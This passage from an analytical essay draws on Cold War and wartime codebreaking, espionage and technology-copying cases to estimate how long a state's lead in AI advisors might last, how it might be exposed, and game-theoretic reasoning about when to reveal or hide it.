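A Soviet clerk first looked up each word in a codebook to find its number. The clerk then added a number from a pad of random digits, without carrying any tens. If the clerk uses each page of the pad only once, nobody without the pad can read the message. But under the pressure of the German invasion of 1941, the Soviet factory made two copies of some pages and sent them to different offices, so two messages sometimes had the same random numbers added to them. A simplified example shows why this was a mistake:

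- First message: 0950 ("battleship") + 3827 (from the pad) = 3777
- Second message: 4416 ("convoy") + 3827 (the same page) = 7233
- The difference between the two encrypted numbers: 7233 − 3777 = 4566
- The difference between the two code numbers: 4416 − 0950 = 4566

Subtracting one encrypted number from the other, again without carrying, removes the pad. A codebreaker who correctly guesses one of the code numbers can then work out the other.

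The codebreakers still had to work out what the code numbers meant. *The Venona Breakthrough* reports that in November 1946 they knew the meanings of about 200 of the 10,000 numbers in the main codebook. The next month the linguist Meredith Gardner translated part of a 1944 telegram about Roosevelt's chances of re-election. Within a few years he and his colleagues had worked out more than 8,400 of the numbers. Even then, each translation took about a year of one person's work.

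Moscow learned of Venona early. Philby, the British liaison officer for the project, was a Soviet agent. In 1951 he warned Donald Maclean, another agent, that the Americans were about to identify him from his wartime traffic, and Maclean fled to Moscow. But Moscow couldn't take back telegrams that the Americans had already copied. The readable telegrams about spies in the United States all dated from 1946 or earlier, and the Americans kept working on them until 1980. The CIA and NSA released the first translations only in July 1995, according to CIA's *Venona*.

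Similarly, if a rival state buys AI advice from a company in the lead state and the company keeps the rival's questions, the lead state could study them for years after the rival has switched to its own model.

### Stolen keys and weakened machines

The two longest-running advantages over current messages didn't depend on brilliant codebreaking. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell cipher keys. Anyone with the keys and a matching machine could read the navy's messages as easily as the navy could. A few weeks later, North Korea captured some of those machines when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo*.

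The keys soon expired, so Walker had to keep delivering new ones. After he retired from the navy in 1976, he relied on a friend who was still serving, and he later recruited his brother and his son. The navy never noticed, but his former wife reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in May 1985. *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* says the damage he did lasted "for decades", which slightly overstates the 17 years, but it judges Weisband's betrayal worse.

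Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than sixty countries, according to *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an informal agreement with American intelligence from 1951 and a licensing deal with the CIA from 1960, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of cipher machines. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. A Washington Post investigation based on the CIA's internal history, carried in the Daily Herald, reports that the Americans then controlled nearly every aspect of the business, including the design of the machines, and sabotaged the machines' algorithms.

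The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA kept the company until 2018, and journalists revealed the operation in February 2020. The 48 years in the table probably overstate the advantage over any one country, because customers could change machines or suppliers. The Soviet Union and China, the states most suspicious of the United States and most able to build their own machines, escaped the operation because they never bought from Crypto AG.

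### How the advantages ended

The endings and interruptions fall into five groups:

- **Routine code changes.** These interrupted British reading of the Luftwaffe for three weeks and of the U-boats for ten months, and German reading of the convoy cipher for about two. In all three cases the codebreakers got back in.
- **Betrayal.** An agent probably ended American reading of Soviet military ciphers. Walker's former wife ended the Soviet advantage over the US Navy.
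- **Disclosure.** The American codebreaker Herbert Yardley published his secrets in 1931, and Japan changed its codes. British ministers had caused a similar loss in 1927, when they quoted Soviet telegrams in public during the ARCOS affair.
- **Discovery by the victim.** Of the eight cases, only Naval Cypher No. 3 clearly ended this way, and the British found out mainly because they were reading German messages themselves.
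- **Never discovered in time.** Germany and Japan lost the war while still using Enigma and Purple. Most of Crypto AG's customers learned the truth after the CIA had given up the company.

The Soviets discovered Venona but couldn't stop it, and the project ended because the old telegrams were no longer worth the work of decrypting them. It therefore fits none of these groups.

Routine system changes never caused a permanent loss in these cases, with the possible exception of Black Friday. A codebreaking team that has studied a system for years knows the operators' habits and can often use them to break the next version. The permanent losses came when someone told the victim that its system had been broken, or when the victim saw evidence too specific to explain away.

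### Why victims ignored warnings

Changing a cipher took a lot of work and was dangerous. The replacement for Naval Cypher No. 3 had to reach ships of three navies before any of them could rely on it, and a ship without the new books might miss a warning about a submarine. Japan would have had to replace machines in embassies around the world, and after June 1941 the fighting between Germany and the Soviet Union cut the railway route to Berlin. Ignoring a vague warning from a foreign intelligence service, by contrast, caused no immediate disruption.

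Many victims also trusted the machine. A standard army Enigma had about 159 million million million possible settings, and German experts reasoned correctly that nobody could try them all. But Bletchley used a method that didn't require trying them all. Enigma never replaced a letter with itself, so a codebreaker could guess a phrase, such as the German for "weather report", and slide it along the encrypted text, ruling out any position where a letter in the guess matched the encrypted letter above it. Machines then tested the remaining positions.

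The people who investigated the warnings had often approved the system themselves. When Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected a leak, the navy's signals staff repeatedly assured him that Enigma was safe. Nomura likewise vouched for his own staff in his first reply to Tokyo, describing how carefully they guarded the codes. Those precautions could not stop someone from working out the machine from intercepted messages.

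There was usually another explanation for the losses too. Allied aircraft did find U-boats by radar, and Allied ships located them by their radio signals. In August 1943 Dönitz ordered his submarines to switch off a radar-warning receiver because he believed that enemy aircraft were homing in on it. Wartime cover stories encouraged such mistakes. Crypto Museum notes that people often accused Crypto AG of building weaknesses into its machines for Western intelligence, and that the company always denied it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he could tell his interrogators nothing useful because he didn't know about the CIA's role. Many governments kept buying the machines after his story became public.

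A government that suspects its AI has been tampered with would face similar difficulties. It would already have connected its files to the system and trained its staff to use it, the supplier would deny any tampering, and bad advice could have an innocent cause. An open-weight model with a hidden bias might therefore stay in use for years after the first warning.

### Comparing codebreaking with AI advice

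The cases in the table are a poor sample of codebreaking in general. Historians write about the systems that mattered in great wars, and they rarely write books about breaks that lasted six weeks. Suppose codebreakers solve ten systems, seven of which stay readable for three months and three for five years. The average is 1.7 years. If the public hears about all three long successes and only one of the short ones, the known cases average 3.8 years.

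Two other problems make the known cases understate how long an advantage can last. The Enigma and Purple advantages ended with the war, so they show only that such an advantage could last at least four or five years. Governments may also still be hiding the longest successes. Crypto AG, now the longest known case, would not have been on any list made before 2020. Nobody can tell how far these errors cancel out, so averaging the eight lengths would be meaningless.

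Most codebreaking advantages also depend on the victim not knowing about them, and discovery would end most of those in the table within months. A lead in AI advice can survive discovery, because the rival would learn only what it had to buy, copy, steal or build.

An advisory lead could also end sooner than a codebreaking advantage. A victim that suspects nothing has no reason to change its codes, so a codebreaking advantage can last for decades with little effort to protect it. An advisory lead lacks this protection, because a rival can close much of the gap by downloading a model, even if it never learns what the lead state's cabinet uses. The five years that the Purple advantage lasted are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for an advisory lead.

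Secrecy could still lengthen a lead in AI advisors a little. If the leading state hid that its advisor was much better than anything on sale, the rival might spend its money and best spies elsewhere. This would help most against a rival that had to steal or build its next model, and hardly at all against one willing to wait until it could download one.

Codebreaking is a much closer match for the theft channel. A rival that has broken into a developer's network and copies each new model as it appears is in Walker's position. Its advantage depends on continuing to copy new models without the developer knowing, and it ends when someone reveals the theft or the developer finds the intruder. The cases suggest that such access could last for years, perhaps more than a decade if the developer trusted its defences as much as the German navy trusted Enigma. During those years the lead state would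 believe it was well ahead, and its leaders might take risks over the small ally that they would not take against an equal.

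## How fast did rivals copy other secret capabilities?

To match an opponent's new bomb or spy satellite, a state usually has to build its own, so these cases are a closer parallel to AI advisors than codebreaking is. In the cases below, the Soviet Union took two to seven years to match an American advance, and it did not catch up fastest where it stole the most information.

### Four years to the Soviet bomb

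The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945.

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without this intelligence. By that estimate, spying saved them roughly one and a half to three years. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, gave the spies less credit, insisting that Soviet scientists still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" (quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

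At the other extreme, History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports a biographer's claim that Norwood alone saved Moscow five years. The claim is hard to believe, because the biographer was her friend and Soviet physicists had already calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of nuclear material.

The Soviets had the American design but lacked the materials to build it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 they didn't know where to get enough uranium. They found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which by their own estimate saved a year on their first experimental reactor. Later they had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year, and the target date slipped from 1947 to 1949. By 1951 over 600,000 people worked on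 the project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

The Soviets needed less time and less help to develop the hydrogen bomb than the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an equivalent three years later. Fuchs had passed on an early American concept, but it did not lead to a working design, and Holloway thinks Soviet physicists found the successful one themselves. By then the Soviet Union had the mines, the reactors and several years of practice.

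Many Americans had expected their monopoly on the atomic bomb to last longer. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even with complete blueprints. Other forecasts were closer. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast that gave the Soviets five years, and a CIA history quotes an intelligence estimate from the same year that they would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Those dates are close to Holloway's estimate of when the Soviets would have built a bomb without spies, so the forecasters may have judged Soviet science and industry fairly well but underestimated the spying. A lead state could make the same mistake if it estimated its AI lead only from what the rival's developers can do on their own.

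### Cameras over the Soviet Union

The American U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, at about 21 kilometres, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Soviet radar tracked it from the start, and Moscow protested within a week, but the Soviets could not stop the flights for almost four years, until a missile shot down Gary Powers's plane on 1 May 1960.

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended because the Soviets learned to shoot the plane down, not because they copied it. They ordered a copy based on the wreckage but cancelled the project in 1962. An AI advisor never has to fly over a rival's territory, so the rival has no direct equivalent of the missile that brought down the U-2. The rival could still mislead the advisor, for example by moving troops in ways that suggest a false plan.

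The United States had a replacement for the U-2 within four months. In August 1960, after more than a dozen failures, a Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet Union's Zenit satellite first returned photographs in April 1962, about 20 months later. Soviet engineers had started work on Zenit before Corona succeeded, and they could build on the rocket and capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into space in 1961. No one has shown that espionage contributed much.

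### Copying IBM

IBM announced its System/360 computers in April 1964 and delivered the first ones in 1965. All the models could run the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a compatible series called Ryad.

Accounts of when they decided differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision around 1964, while the official history dated it to December 1969. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, describes practical work on the machines in 1967 and 1968, before the official date. Time reported that KGB agents "evidently" took an IBM 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s.

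The first Ryad models reached customers around 1972, about seven years after IBM's. Even that date overstates the programme's progress. In a 1970s memo, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, CIA analysts judged it at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away. IBM had meanwhile moved on to System/370. The Soviet bloc copied that too, and its versions appeared in the later 1970s, again six or seven years after the originals. The lag barely changed because a state that waits for each new product before copying it can't easily catch up.

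The Soviets copied IBM's computers partly because many programs already existed for them. A copied program would run as soon as the Soviets had a compatible computer, but making reliable circuits and disk drives took years. Model weights are more like the programs than the computers, and a rival state may already own suitable chips.

| Capability | American date | Soviet date | Lag in years | Part played by espionage |
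|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4.1 | Large: supplied the design and saved perhaps 1.5–3 years |
| Full-scale hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 | Small: the stolen concept failed |
| U-2 spy plane | July 1956 | No copy; shot down May 1960 | 3.8 until the shootdown | None known in the shootdown |
| Photographic satellite | August 1960 | April 1962 | 1.7 | Little known |
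| IBM System/360 | 1965 | About 1972 | 7 | Copied design; reported theft of a machine |

The lag is longest for the computers, which the Soviets copied most openly, and shortest for the satellites. A state has most reason to copy where it is furthest behind, so this doesn't show that copying slowed the Soviets down. A rival's existing skills and factories seem to explain the differences better. China, which has strong AI developers, would probably match an American model far sooner than a state that has none.

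### Why a stolen design may not be enough

The Soviet bomb was slower to build than the original even with Fuchs's documents. MacKenzie, in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi, blames this partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but haven't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Their argument has three premises:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as written instructions.
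2. People gain this knowledge by working beside someone who has it, or by their own trial and error.
3. Stolen documents therefore leave the thief to repeat much of the original work.

Britain took five years from 1947 to build a bomb, compared with about three for the Americans, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory. The British couldn't stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials have claimed that China later gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, and that Pakistan took several years to master the design's implosion system.

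Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that American designers were emphatic that even computer programs of up to a million lines couldn't replace human judgement. The designers had a motive for thinking so, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which they used to train that judgement. The researchers acknowledge this, but note that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

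The dates are weaker evidence because both the Soviet and British programmes had to produce plutonium, and even a country with perfect instructions would have needed reactors. We therefore can't tell how much of a four-year delay was spent learning unwritten skills. Groves's failed prediction is also a reason not to treat know-how and industry as a barrier that lasts for decades.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become harder since then. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought in about three years, but they think China has struggled to match American stealth fighters because weapons have become so much more complex. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they said that a copier needs an advanced industrial base, and that recruiting one engineer achieves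 little because the know-how is spread among so many people. Stolen plans leave out production methods, and a tiny impurity in a turbine blade can destroy an engine. China had worked on such engines since the 1980s and spent over $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its best ones still exploded in ground tests.

China's J-20 entered service in 2017, almost twelve years after the American F-22, and the Gillis doubt that it is as good. But by 2021 some J-20s were flying with Chinese engines, so the obstacle had only delayed China. Theft may have shortened the delay considerably. An analyst in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) estimates that espionage and Russian help together cut China's gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15.

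### Do the premises hold for model weights?

A model's weights contain most of what Fuchs's documents left out. MacKenzie counts knowledge as explicit if people can store it and pass it on in computer files. The engineers who train a model can't write down how it judges whether a threat will work, just as a cyclist can't explain how to balance. But the weights contain that ability, so a thief can copy it without understanding it. To hand over the equivalent, Fuchs would have had to deliver a finished bomb and a machine for duplicating it.

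A rival can run the weights on chips that it buys, rents or smuggles, without building a new industry. A closed model might be harder to run if its developer had built it around unusual chips or private software, but competent engineers could probably work around that in weeks or a few months.

Small mistakes are also much less dangerous. The rival can check that its copy matches the original file bit for bit, which nobody can do with a turbine blade. It could still set the model up badly, but it can check for this by running public tests on its copy and comparing the scores with the developer's.

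So the tacit-knowledge argument mostly fails for running a copied model. The Soviets needed four years to build their bomb and seven for their computers, but those times are a poor guide to how long a rival would need to use weights it already has.

### Training the next model

The argument is stronger when the rival wants to build the next model. The weights don't reveal which data the developer rejected, which experiments failed or how its engineers rescued a failing training run. A state with no experienced developers could have a perfect copy of today's best model and still need years to train a better one. Its position would be much like Pakistan's with the Chinese bomb design.

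The barrier looks far lower for China. Chinese developers train models that trail American ones by months, and that lag already reflects any tacit knowledge they lack. They also learn from published methods and from engineers who change jobs. If RAND's workshop participants were right that a major idea could leak through an overheard phone call, some of the most valuable know-how isn't tacit.

AI also differs from a bomb because a copied model can help build its successor. If Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is true, Alibaba's operators used Claude to help build their training systems. A stolen model could explain an error in a training run or suggest what to try next. It is uncertain how far this help can replace experience, because the model may contain little information about its developer's unpublished methods.

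### Getting leaders to use what spies bring

A rival government also has to learn how to use the advisor, and that experience is harder to copy. Its officials need to know when to overrule the advisor, much as weapons designers need to know when to distrust their computer programs.

The Soviet bomb programme shows how long leaders can ignore secrets their spies have stolen. According to Holloway, a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for almost a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the report was a trap. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov saw it in late 1942, he recognised it as the work of very good physicists. Stalin still waited until two weeks after Hiroshima to make the bomb his highest priority.

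Like Beria, the leaders of a rival state could hesitate to trust stolen secrets, because the lead state might have planted an AI advisor that gives bad advice at the worst moment. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, but one correct prediction of a crisis could be luck, so the rival's leaders might need to see many good forecasts before they trusted the model with a decision about war.

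## Does acting on better advice reveal the capability behind it?

Even if the lead state hides its AI advisor, a rival's leaders can watch what the lead state does. If its threats keep working and its predictions keep coming true, the rival's leaders may start to wonder why. Governments with secret sources have long risked exposing them by acting on what they learned, and they haven't always managed that risk well.

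On 12 May 1927 British police raided the London offices of ARCOS, a Soviet trading company, to look for a stolen military document, but didn't find it. The government wanted to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, so in Parliament the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, and his colleagues quoted Soviet telegrams that British codebreakers had deciphered. Lord Curzon, as foreign secretary, had quoted such telegrams in a note to Moscow in 1923 without permanent damage. This time Moscow switched its diplomatic messages to pads of random digits, like those in the Venona case, and Britain lost the source.

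A leader could expose an AI advisor in the same way. When President Lee of South Korea published Gemini's answer about cabinet meetings, he revealed nothing secret, because anyone can use Gemini. If a head of government quoted a secret advisor's forecast to persuade a sceptical legislature, the rival would learn that the advisor existed and could later check how accurate the forecast was.

British commanders were more careful in the Second World War. In March 1941 decrypted messages, some of them from Enigma, showed that the Italian fleet was about to attack convoys to Greece. Admiral Andrew Cunningham sent a flying boat to where it and the Italian ships would see each other. He also went ashore in Alexandria with his golf clubs, to fool the Japanese consul, and sailed after dark. The Italians lost five warships near Cape Matapan and could attribute their discovery to the flying boat. British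 forces used the same trick against convoys supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa, although a convoy might get through while they waited for a plane to "discover" it.

The Americans took a bigger risk in April 1943, when they decoded the timetable for a visit by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, to bases near Bougainville. Admiral Chester Nimitz's intelligence officer, when asked, told him that Japan had no one as able to replace Yamamoto. On 18 April, American fighters flew hundreds of miles over the sea, met Yamamoto's plane almost exactly on time and shot it down. The cover story was that coastwatchers had seen him board. This was a weak explanation for such precise timing, but the Japanese navy kept its main code system.

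### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

German bombers killed more than 500 people in Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. Historians have disputed the popular story that Churchill knew the target from Enigma decrypts and left the city undefended to protect the secret. Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer who had managed the distribution of the decrypts, made the story famous in a 1974 memoir. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) cites the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn, who both denied that the British had let the city burn on purpose.

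The decrypts had warned of a very large raid called Moonlight Sonata, but the British couldn't identify the target from them. One contained the word "Korn", which turned out to be the German code name for Coventry. A captured airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but air intelligence thought London more likely. Churchill had set out for the country that afternoon but turned back to London when he read the latest warning, apparently because he too expected the bombs to fall there.

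A few hours before the raid, British listeners found the German navigation beams crossing over Coventry. The Germans knew that the British looked for these beams, so the beams could have explained any defence of the city without exposing a secret source. The British did try to jam the beams, but they set the jammers to the wrong frequency. Anybody with a secret source does face the dilemma in the story, whether to act on the source and risk revealing it, but that wasn't why Coventry burned.

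### When is a secret worth risking?

Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, treated this as a problem of timing. A spy, a double agent or a broken code can be used to surprise a rival, but doing so may expose it. The stakes vary from one event to the next, so he advised using the secret only when they reach a set threshold.

He illustrates the rule in his notes with a die. The values he gives fit a game in which a player pays $3.50 for each roll and may once exchange a roll for $3 per spot. On average, the player earns $7 by taking the first roll and $8.25, the most possible, by waiting for a three or better, but loses $3 by holding out for a six. Stopping too early therefore costs this player much less than waiting too long.

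Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the idea for secret ways into computer systems. They describe each one by two probabilities:

- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it now.
- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it now.

Let q be the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G the average stakes in such years, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. In a year when the owner acts, it gains G and keeps the secret with probability S. In other years it gains nothing and keeps the secret with probability P. The secret's total value V is therefore:

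V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

The table applies this to two invented cases. In both, a die roll sets each year's stakes and w is 0.9. The broken code would probably last if its owner never used it, but using it would probably expose it. Rivals are catching up with the AI advisor, so it has an even chance of losing its superiority within a year whatever its owner does, and using it speeds them up only slightly.

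| Act when the roll is at least | Value of the broken code (P = 0.9, S = 0.1) | Value of the AI advisor (P = 0.5, S = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 5.88 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.24 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.79 |

The codebreakers should wait for a four, but the owner of the advisor should use it every year. This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Even if discovery made the rival hurry enough to lower S to 0.2, the best threshold for the advisor would rise only from one to two.

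Rare, enormous stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six rolls were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the codebreakers should wait for 16. The advisor's owner should still act every year, though acting would be only slightly better than waiting. A government that expects one great crisis in the next few months might reasonably save its advisor for that.

Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt in rare-earth exports to Japan in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China produced 97% of the world's exports of these metals, and Japan released him within three days. Importing countries then invested in mines elsewhere. They argue that China wasted leverage that would have lasted for years on a fairly minor dispute. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and gained considerable leverage over the United States, so the first use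 had not made the tactic ineffective. A secret's owner can easily misjudge how much using it once will reduce its future value.

Axelrod also warned in his 1979 paper that when a government saves its deceptions for important moments, its opponents get used to predicting its routine behaviour correctly and become too confident just when the stakes rise. An AI advisor that had learned from years of the rival's routine behaviour could make the same mistake in the border crisis. Its good record on small disputes would make the head of government it advises more likely to believe it.

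### Showing the capability on purpose

A secret capability can't deter anyone, but revealing it may help an adversary counter it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), studied this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries, using the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can duplicate that capability, and so has a fallback, and when it doubts that the adversary can counter it.

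An AI advisor meets the duplication condition quite well, because the lead state has a newer model on the way. But rivals differ in how well they can respond to the discovery. A small state with no AI developers could do little except look for a model elsewhere, so the lead state might gain by letting it know that bluffs won't work. China could give its own developers more chips and redirect its spies. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that revealed technology spreads, which is a greater worry for an advisor than for most weapons.

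A state can also show what it can do without showing how. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) suggests revealing, for example, that a missile can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding its technical data. Similarly, the lead state could give a neutral country a sealed list of fifty forecasts, to be opened in front of the rival a year later. The two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand. Otherwise, the lead state could prepare several lists and produce only the one that turned out well.

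Without such a test, the rival would have to judge by appearances. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, which kept better missiles out of sight. A government could impress its rivals with an AI advisor that writes brilliant memos but forecasts badly. It might even want them to overreact. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes revealing part of a capability so that competitors spend money defending against something they only half understand.

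### Two games about hiding what you know

The lead state might also use its advice every day while hiding that it knows anything. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when this helps the informed player, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their games, two players repeat the same round and see each other's moves. One player knows a fact that the other doesn't, and one player's gain is the other's loss. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) works through the standard examples.

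Suppose the lead state and its rival dispute two fishing grounds, only one of which has fish. The lead state's advisor has worked out which. The rival thinks there is a probability p that the fish are in the north. Each day the lead state sends its boats to one of the grounds, and the rival sends its patrol to one. The lead state gains 1 if its boats reach the fish while the patrol is elsewhere. The rival sees where the boats go but not what they catch.

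| Boats go | Patrol goes | Gain if fish are north | Gain if fish are south | Average gain, by the rival's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | 1 | 0 | p |
| North | North | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | North | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p = ½, a lead state that simply sends its boats to the fish gains ½ on average on the first day, because the rival is guessing. But the rival now knows where the fish are and keeps its patrol there, so the lead state gains nothing after that.

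To hide what it knows, the lead state must choose where to send the boats without regard to where the fish are. Its best way to do so is to send them north with probability 1 − p. If the patrol is in the south, the average gain is (1 − p) × p, and if the patrol is in the north, it is p × (1 − p). Either way, the gain is:

u(p) = p(1 − p)

That is ¼ a day when p is ½. After two days, hiding the knowledge has earned the lead state as much as using it openly, and from the third day it has earned more. The lead state does better still if it knows when the game will end, because it can hide until the last day and then send its boats straight to the fish. Similarly, a state whose advisory lead is about to end, for example because the rival will download an equally good model next month, has little reason to keep hiding what it knows.

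In the other example, openness wins. The lead state has two sea routes for its supply ships, and knows that one of them is exposed to attack. The rival thinks there is a probability p that it is the northern one. The lead state loses 1 if its ships take the exposed route on a day when the rival is waiting there. If it uses what it knows, it always takes the safe route and loses nothing. The rival soon learns which route is exposed but can't profit, because no ships use it. If the lead state hides its knowledge by choosing routes at random, the rival sometimes catches a ship, and the result is:

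u(p) = −p(1 − p)

At even odds, hiding costs ¼ a day and using the knowledge costs nothing.

Hiding is best when the graph of u(p) is a hill, as with p(1 − p), and full use is best when it is a valley, as with −p(1 − p). For graphs with both hills and valleys, Aumann and Maschler proved that the best long-run result is the lowest hill-shaped curve that never dips below u(p). Reaching it can require partial disclosure. In one of Renault's examples, hiding and full use both earn nothing. The informed player does better by choosing one of two actions at the start, with a ¾ chance of choosing the one that fits the facts, and repeating it in every round. The rival's belief then moves only from 50% to 75% or 25%, and the informed player earns 1 a round.

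An advisor's knowledge can be of either kind. In the border crisis, it might discover that the rival's banks depend on a single foreign clearing house. This is like the fish, because the rival will fix the weakness once the lead state's threats reveal it. If the advisor instead finds that one of the lead state's own planned sanctions would backfire, the lead state can drop the plan and lose nothing if the rival notices. Advice that prevents the lead state's own mistakes is therefore usually safe to follow openly, while advice that exploits the rival's mistakes needs more care if the rival can correct them.

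Real facts also change. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which the hidden fact can change between rounds. The rival's knowledge gradually goes out of date, so the informed player can alternate between periods of hiding and periods of revealing. A government also plays several games at once. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives an example in which the informed player does best by revealing a fact in one game and hiding it in another, and so can't get the best result in both. A secret that helps in trade talks may be worth more in a border crisis, and using it in the talks would spoil it for the crisis.

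### How many good decisions would give the advisor away?

In those games, the rival knows from the start that its opponent is better informed. A real rival may only suspect this, and has to judge from results. Suppose its analysts think there is a 1% chance that the lead state has a superior advisor. They believe the lead state's decisions succeed 50% of the time without one and 60% with one.

The odds start at 1 to 99. Each success is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if the advisor exists, so it multiplies the odds by 1.2. Each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the advisor does exist and 60% of decisions succeed, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by this much per decision:

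0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

To reach even odds, the log-odds must rise by ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 230 decisions. If the advisor raises the success rate to 80%, each decision adds 0.193, so about 24 are enough.

If the rival can judge 20 such decisions a year, judging 24 would take about fourteen months and judging 230 more than eleven years. By then the rival would probably have matched the original model, though the lead state might be ahead with a newer one. The result also depends heavily on luck. After 230 decisions, the rival's belief would still be below about 5% in roughly one case in six, and above 95% in another sixth of cases.

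The lead state could hide better by following the advisor in only half its decisions. Its success rate would fall to 55%, and the rival would need about 920 decisions to reach even odds. The lead state would get 46 extra successes before that point instead of 23, but over 46 years. Such restraint might make sense for a state that has broken a rival's code and hopes to keep reading its messages for a generation, but it would waste most of an advisory lead that lasts months.

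The calculation leaves out several things that could speed up or slow down detection:

- **Decisions differ.** A threat to a weak neighbour is easier than one to a great power. The rival can't know that the normal success rate is 50%, and a run of easy cases would look like a better advisor.
- **Outcomes are hard to judge.** Nobody may agree for years on whether a sanction worked. If the rival misjudges one outcome in five, it needs about 640 decisions instead of 230.
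- **Decisions affect one another.** One successful threat may make the next three easier, so four successes are not four separate pieces of evidence.
- **Success has other causes.** The lead state may have better spies, a stronger army or a luckier leader.
- **Spies may report the capability directly.** One report that is ten times as likely if the advisor exists raises a 1% belief to about 9%, as much as more than a hundred decisions would.
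- **The rival may already suspect it.** Governments announce AI contracts in public. From a starting belief of 10%, the numbers fall to about 110 decisions and 11.

One extraordinary success can also be stronger evidence than hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose a fighter patrol had a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting Yamamoto by luck and a 1 in 2 chance with his timetable. The meeting would multiply the odds that the code was broken by 500, raising the probability from 1% to 83%. The coastwatcher cover story offered another explanation, as did the flying boat at Matapan. An advisor's successes are rarely so precise. If the rival withdraws its troops after a private threat, the cause could be good advice or a nervous finance minister.

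### Copying the strategy without the AI

A rival might also learn better strategies by watching what the lead state's advisor recommends, and it could use them without any AI of its own. This would be more useful to the rival than just learning that the lead state has a good advisor.

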